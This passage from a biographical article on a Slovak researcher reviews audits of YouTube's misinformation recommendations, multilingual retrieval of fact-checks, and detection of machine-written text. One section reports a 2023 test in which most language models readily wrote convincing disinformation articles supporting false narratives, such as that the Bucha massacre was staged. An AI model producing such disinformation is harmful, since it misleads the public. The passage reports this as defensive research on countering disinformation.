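The audit covered five long-established conspiracy theories, in English and from one place in the United States. It did not include QAnon or propaganda about Russia's war in Ukraine. The bots watched videos and ran searches, but did not like videos, subscribe to channels or click on recommendations. Sock puppets in other audits had similar limits, and *AutoLike* (2025) describes them as "often hardcoded and static scripts". Few people are likely to watch 40 conspiracy videos in a row and then 40 that refute them. The audit is therefore better evidence of how YouTube could respond to a user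 than of what its users typically saw.

Even so, Srba and colleagues argued that outsiders should run such audits continuously. Under the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, the platforms mostly reported on their own progress and were reluctant to give researchers the data to check it. A single audit also goes out of date as the algorithm and the videos change. When the team looked again a year later, 64 of the 449 videos promoting misinformation (14%) were no longer available, compared with 8 of the 760 debunking it (1%).

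Continuous audits would be a lot of work. In *Black-box Audit of YouTube’s Video Recommendation*, a short 2022 version of the study, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues called for bots that behave more like real types of user, automatic labelling that still works when the topics change, and human oversight of the results. They also wanted audits to cover several platforms and languages.

The comparison with 2019 had shown that outside auditors would have trouble explaining their findings, even if they audited continuously. An auditor with access to the algorithm could separate its effects from those of new videos, but would need the platform's cooperation. Srba and colleagues did not expect independent researchers to get such access soon, even under new EU law.

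Later research supports the worry about old findings. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), which repeated earlier audits of that platform, reports poor reproducibility and findings that held only for a short time. YouTube's official data interface no longer offers the functions that made many audits possible, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). Móro and his co-authors had their bots collect recommendations through an ordinary browser but relied on the interface for titles and descriptions.

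The results from March 2021 describe how YouTube worked then. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) examined whether reading articles on other websites affects YouTube's recommendations, which the 2021 bots could not show. Its sock puppets visited 20 news articles a day for five days without logging in to Google. Some used Chrome, which allowed Google to track them across websites, and others used Brave, which blocks such tracking.

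In preliminary results from 100 sock puppets, recommendations in Chrome became slightly more similar to claims that fact-checkers had rejected, by 0.0134 on a scale from −1 to 1. This increase did not appear in Brave. Chouaki and colleagues measured similarity by comparing each video's title and transcript with the text of those claims. A video that debunks a claim may resemble it as closely as one that promotes it, so the increase does not necessarily mean that YouTube recommended more misinformation.

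## Fact-checking, machine-generated text and his current role, 2023 to 2026

Between the two versions of the YouTube audit, Móro co-authored *Autonomation, Not Automation* (2022), a study of what European fact-checkers do and need, with Andrea Hrckova, Srba, Šimko and Bieliková. Fact-checkers needed, among other things, a better way to search existing fact-checks. A Slovak fact-checker might spend a day on a claim that a Polish colleague refuted last month, because the refutation is in Polish. Researchers had built tools for this, but mostly for English.

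The task is called fact-checked claim retrieval. A program takes a social media post and ranks claims that fact-checkers have already examined by how relevant they are to the post. It doesn't decide whether the post is true. A person reads the top results and judges whether any applies.

### Matching a post with a fact-check

The simplest method counts the words that a post and a claim have in common, so it fails when the two are in different languages, unless a program translates them first. A text embedding model instead turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and people train it to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The program can then compare a post p with a claim c by the angle between their vectors:

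sim(p, c) = (p · c) / (‖p‖ ‖c‖)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a Spanish post has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a Portuguese fact-check of the same rumour has (0.6, 0.8) and an unrelated English fact-check has (0.8, −0.6). All three have length 1, so the similarity to the post is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the Portuguese fact-check and 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 for the English one. The Portuguese fact-check ranks first, even if it shares no words with the post.

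To test such methods, Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval*, built a dataset called MultiClaim. Móro was the third of ten authors. MultiClaim has 205,751 fact-checks in 39 languages, 28,092 posts in 27 languages and 31,305 pairs of a post and a fact-check that applies to it. In 4,212 of the pairs, the post and the fact-check are in different languages.

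The team used pairs of posts and fact-checks that fact-checkers had already matched. Some fact-checks list the posts they review in a machine-readable field, and Facebook and Instagram label false posts with a warning that links to the fact-check. When three of the authors checked 100 random pairs, 87 of the posts contained the claim in their text, and the other 13 made the claim in a picture or video.

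In 2023, translating everything into English worked best. The best English model ranked the right fact-check in its top ten 83% of the time when the post and fact-check were in the same language, and 56% of the time when they were in different languages. The best results on the original texts were 70% and 22%. However, translation can remove a useful clue, which is the original language. The team's example is a claim that schools will reopen on 18 January. In English it could be about any country, but a reader who knows that the original was in Bengali can guess Bangladesh.

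These scores probably understate how useful the methods were. Fact-checkers had linked each post to one or two fact-checks, so other equally suitable ones counted as mistakes. Pikuliak and colleagues checked the top results for 87 posts by hand and found 719 correct matches, only 96 of which were in the dataset. By this count, the best English model, without extra training, had found a suitable fact-check for 93% of the posts, instead of 70%.

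Other researchers have since used MultiClaim to study how claims spread. In *MultiClaimNet* (2025), Panchendrarajan, Míguez and Zubiaga grouped MultiClaim's fact-checks into clusters of similar claims, and about half of the clusters contained claims in more than one language.

### SemEval 2025 Task 7

Móro then helped organise a competition on the same problem at SemEval, a series of events in which research teams build systems for a shared language-processing task. Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025) report in *SemEval-2025 Task 7* that 179 participants registered and 31 teams submitted results. Móro was the second of ten authors.

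In the monolingual track, each post and its fact-check were in the same language. Teams could train on eight languages, and the organisers added Polish and Turkish to the test without warning. In the crosslingual track, the languages could differ, and systems had to search 272,447 claims. The organisers left some same-language pairs in this track so that systems couldn't gain an advantage by ignoring every claim in the post's language.

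The winning team, PINGAN AI, found a correct fact-check in the top ten for 96.0% of posts in the monolingual track and 85.9% in the crosslingual one. The organisers' best baseline system reached 85.9% and 70.5%. Translation also no longer gave an advantage. In the monolingual track, a team that translated everything into English and a team that used the original texts both scored 93.8%.

Peng and colleagues concluded from the generally lower scores for Polish and Turkish that languages missing from the training data remain a big challenge. But the winner did slightly worse on English (91.6%), which was in the training data, than on Polish (92.6%) or Turkish (94.8%). The languages were also not equally hard, since the English search covered 145,287 claims and the Polish one 8,796.

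The crosslingual score also reflects a narrower mix of languages than its name suggests. Of the 5,322 pairs in that test, 1,923 were in a single language, and 2,337 of the remaining 3,399 linked a Hindi post to an English fact-check. A system could score well and still be of little use to someone trying to match a Slovak post with a Portuguese fact-check. Peng and colleagues warn that English appears in most of the crosslingual pairs.

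### When the languages always differ

*Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes multilingual search, where the right fact-check may be in any language, including that of the post, from crosslingual search, where it is always in a different one. Móro was the third of four authors, and the other three worked at Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, Italy. The team used an updated version of MultiClaim with 47 languages in 283 combinations, without translating any of the text.

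Training the embedding model requires pairs of posts and fact-checks that match and pairs that don't. For the original MultiClaim experiments, the team had made the mismatched pairs at random. The models soon had little left to learn from them, since a post about vaccines and a fact-check about football, for example, are easy to tell apart. Ramponi and colleagues instead paired each post with the ten wrong fact-checks most similar to it. In one of their examples, the post and the wrong fact-check both mention abortion and nine months, but one is about California and the other about Ohio.

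They also tried re-ranking, which needs no training. The embedding model picks 30 candidates, and a large language model (LLM), the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, puts them in order. The percentages below show how often one widely used embedding model had the right fact-check in its top ten:

| Method | Multilingual | Crosslingual |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model alone | 79.7% | 63.2% |
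| Trained with random mismatches | 81.3% | 65.8% |
| Trained with similar mismatches | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Re-ranked by an LLM | 83.2% | 72.8% |

Both techniques helped far more when the languages differed. With re-ranking, a larger embedding model reached 80.1% in the crosslingual setting. The gains look much smaller in the multilingual average because most of its pairs contain two texts in the same language, so the crosslingual results are more relevant to a fact-checking organisation that wants to search foreign databases. Re-ranking was expensive, at about $50 per experiment, and it can't recover a fact-check that the embedding model left out of the first 30.

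According to *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), most work on the task still covers English or a few other major languages, so researchers know little about how performance varies across the rest.

### Disinformation written by language models

Better retrieval helps find old claims in new wording, but LLMs could produce new wording in any quantity. In 2023, Móro and five KInIT colleagues tested how readily the models would write disinformation. *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2023), on which Móro was fourth author, used 20 false or misleading narratives from the work of fact-checkers, such as the claim that the Bucha massacre was staged. The team asked ten models for news articles supporting each narrative. Half of the requests gave only a title, and half added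 a paragraph of background. With three articles per request, the models produced 1,200 texts.

Two members of the team rated each of 840 of the texts, from seven models, on whether it read like a news article, supported the narrative and offered new arguments for or against it. Falcon, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, refused 35 of its 120 requests and attached a disclaimer to 11 more articles. ChatGPT refused three and attached 12 disclaimers. The raters found no refusals or disclaimers from the other five models. Vicuna and the largest version of GPT-3 were the most dangerous, since their texts rarely contradicted a narrative and supported it with convincing made-up details.

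The models disputed famous hoaxes more often than obscure ones. For example, they were more likely to dispute that vaccines cause autism than to dispute a rumour about voting cards in Nigeria, possibly because their training data contained fewer texts refuting the rumour. They were also more compliant when the request included background information. The results cover only models from 2023 and text in English, and later models may behave quite differently. The team didn't test whether the articles persuaded anyone.

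They tried using GPT-4 as a rater so that others could cheaply repeat the test on new models. Its average ratings showed roughly the same pattern as those from human raters, but it was unreliable on individual texts. It marked 52 of Falcon's articles as containing disclaimers, while people had found them in 11.

Software could usually recognise the articles as machine-written. The best detector had an AUC of 0.97, which means it would score a random machine-written text higher than a random human-written one 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the test included only 73 human-written articles, and the detector was trained on news articles, the same kind of text it was tested on.

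### Why short posts are hard to classify

A social media post gives a detector much less text to analyze than an article does. Many detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model and average the result, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable. If the words were independent, the random error of an average over n words would be proportional to 1/√n, so it would be almost seven times as large for a nine-word post as for a 400-word article. Posts are also full of slang, spelling mistakes, hashtags and emoticons, which are rare in most detectors' training data, and many posts are in languages that the training data doesn't cover.

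*MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024), on which Móro was the third of four authors, introduced a dataset to measure the problem. The dataset contains 472,097 texts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp. People wrote about 58,000 of them, and seven LLMs produced the rest by paraphrasing the human posts three times.

The best ready-made detector had an AUC of 0.76, while models that the team trained on MultiSocial reached up to 0.98. So detectors could handle the informal style if they were trained on enough of it.

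Discord posts were the easiest to classify even though they were the shortest, with a median of nine words. Posts from Gab, a network known for abusive content, were the hardest. The platforms differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how length affects classification.

The 0.98 is close to a best case, because most of the test texts came from the same LLMs as the training texts. Detectors trained only on Discord posts had an average AUC of 0.82 on Twitter, compared with 0.95 for detectors trained on Telegram. On news articles from an unfamiliar LLM, some methods that need no training could beat the trained detectors. Because new LLMs keep appearing, detectors need regular retesting. Macko, Móro and Srba returned to the problem in *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2025).

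### How much disinformation do machines write?

The team combined the two lines of research by running its detectors on the posts in MultiClaim. *Beyond Speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), on which Móro is the fourth of seven authors, examines how much of the material that fact-checkers deal with is machine-written. The team used two detectors and, roughly, counted a post as machine-written only if one was certain and the other did not rule it out.

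The detectors flagged 0.93% of posts from 2021, 1.85% of posts from 2023 (the first full year after ChatGPT's release) and 2.15% of posts from early 2024. The share was highest in Polish (4.7%) and French (4.2%).

In tests on labelled texts, at least 93% of those flagged were machine-written. From this, Macko and colleagues inferred that at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts were machine-written or machine-edited. The inference is weak because machine-written texts made up at least half of those tests but make up only a small share of the MultiClaim posts. On MultiSocial, the detectors caught 50% of the machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 1.08% of the human ones. At those rates, if 200 of 10,000 posts were machine-written, the detectors would correctly flag about 100 and wrongly flag about 106, so only about half of the flagged posts would be machine-written.

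The increase from 2021 to 2023 is better evidence than the 2023 level, because ChatGPT did not exist in 2021 and most of that year's 0.93% may be false alarms. If the false alarm rate stayed the same and the detectors still caught half of the machine-written posts, the additional 0.92 percentage points would mean that about 1.9% of the 2023 posts were machine-written. That is close to the original estimate, but it relies on the detectors working the same way on posts from different years. A flagged post may also be one that a person wrote and a program translated or polished.

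### Credibility signals

Knowing whether a machine wrote a text is little help in deciding whether to believe it. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 papers and treats machine authorship as one of many signals that a reader or a program might take into account. Móro was the fourth of 13 authors, who included journalists from Agence France-Presse and Deutsche Welle as well as computer scientists.

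A typical fake news detector gives a single verdict. Srba and colleagues argue that such detectors often fail on new topics and can't show how they reached their verdicts. In credibility assessment, a program first looks for separate signals, such as biased wording, a logical fallacy or a claim that fact-checkers have rejected, and then combines them into a score. It can also skip the score and show the signals to the reader, like a nutrition label on food.

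The survey covers nine categories of signal, three of them in detail: factuality, subjectivity and bias; persuasion techniques and logical fallacies; and claims and their veracity. Srba and colleagues found that researchers mostly studied one category at a time, used inconsistent terms and had no agreed scale for credibility.

Separate signals are easier to check than a verdict, but combining them still takes judgement. A score that gives a lot of weight to style would misjudge a true appeal for earthquake victims that is emotional and one-sided, as well as a false claim about a medicine written in dry, neutral prose.

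### Present position

KInIT's member page gives Móro's position as "Researcher", while KInIT's mentor page calls him "Senior researcher". The member page highlights four EU-funded projects:

- VIGILANT, short for Vital IntelliGence to Investigate ILlegAl DisiNformaTion, is about investigating disinformation that breaks the law. It helped to fund the 2023 study of LLMs.
- AI-CODE uses AI to counter false information, and supported the paper on crosslingual retrieval.
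- CEDMO, the Central European Digital Media Observatory, also works against false information. It supported MultiClaim.
- Eyes4ICU is a doctoral network that uses eye tracking to understand and model how people interact with computer systems.

Móro has kept up his earlier interest in personalisation through research that uses eye tracking. With Bieliková, he co-supervises Santiago de Leon-Martinez, who began a doctorate in 2022 on recommender systems that take screen layout into account. They study carousels, the rows of films or products that users of streaming services and online shops can swipe through. *RecGaze* (de Leon-Martinez, Moro and colleagues, 2025) presents the first dataset to record people's gaze on such screens, along with their clicks, cursor movements and reasons for choosing a film. Each participant used 40 different carousel screens. *Riding the Carousel* (de Leon-Martinez,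 Moro and colleagues, 2025) uses the data to analyse how people browse, including how they move from one row to the next. Earlier recommender research had mostly assumed that people read a single ranked list, starting at the top.

In 2024 Móro spent five weeks with the Digital Humanities group at Fondazione Bruno Kessler. The TAILOR Connectivity Fund funded the visit, which started the collaboration on crosslingual retrieval. KInIT also lists Penn State University and the universities of Sheffield, Calabria, Lugano and British Columbia among his collaborators, and says he has worked on several industry projects.

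He reviews for two journals of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one on recommender systems and one on the web, and for conferences including RecSys, where the YouTube audit won its award. He is also treasurer of the ACM Slovakia Chapter.

The International Digital Security Forum (IDSF) announced him as a speaker on VIGILANT. Its profile describes his recent work as research on how people can misuse AI to produce false information and how AI can help detect it or limit its impact, with a focus on text.
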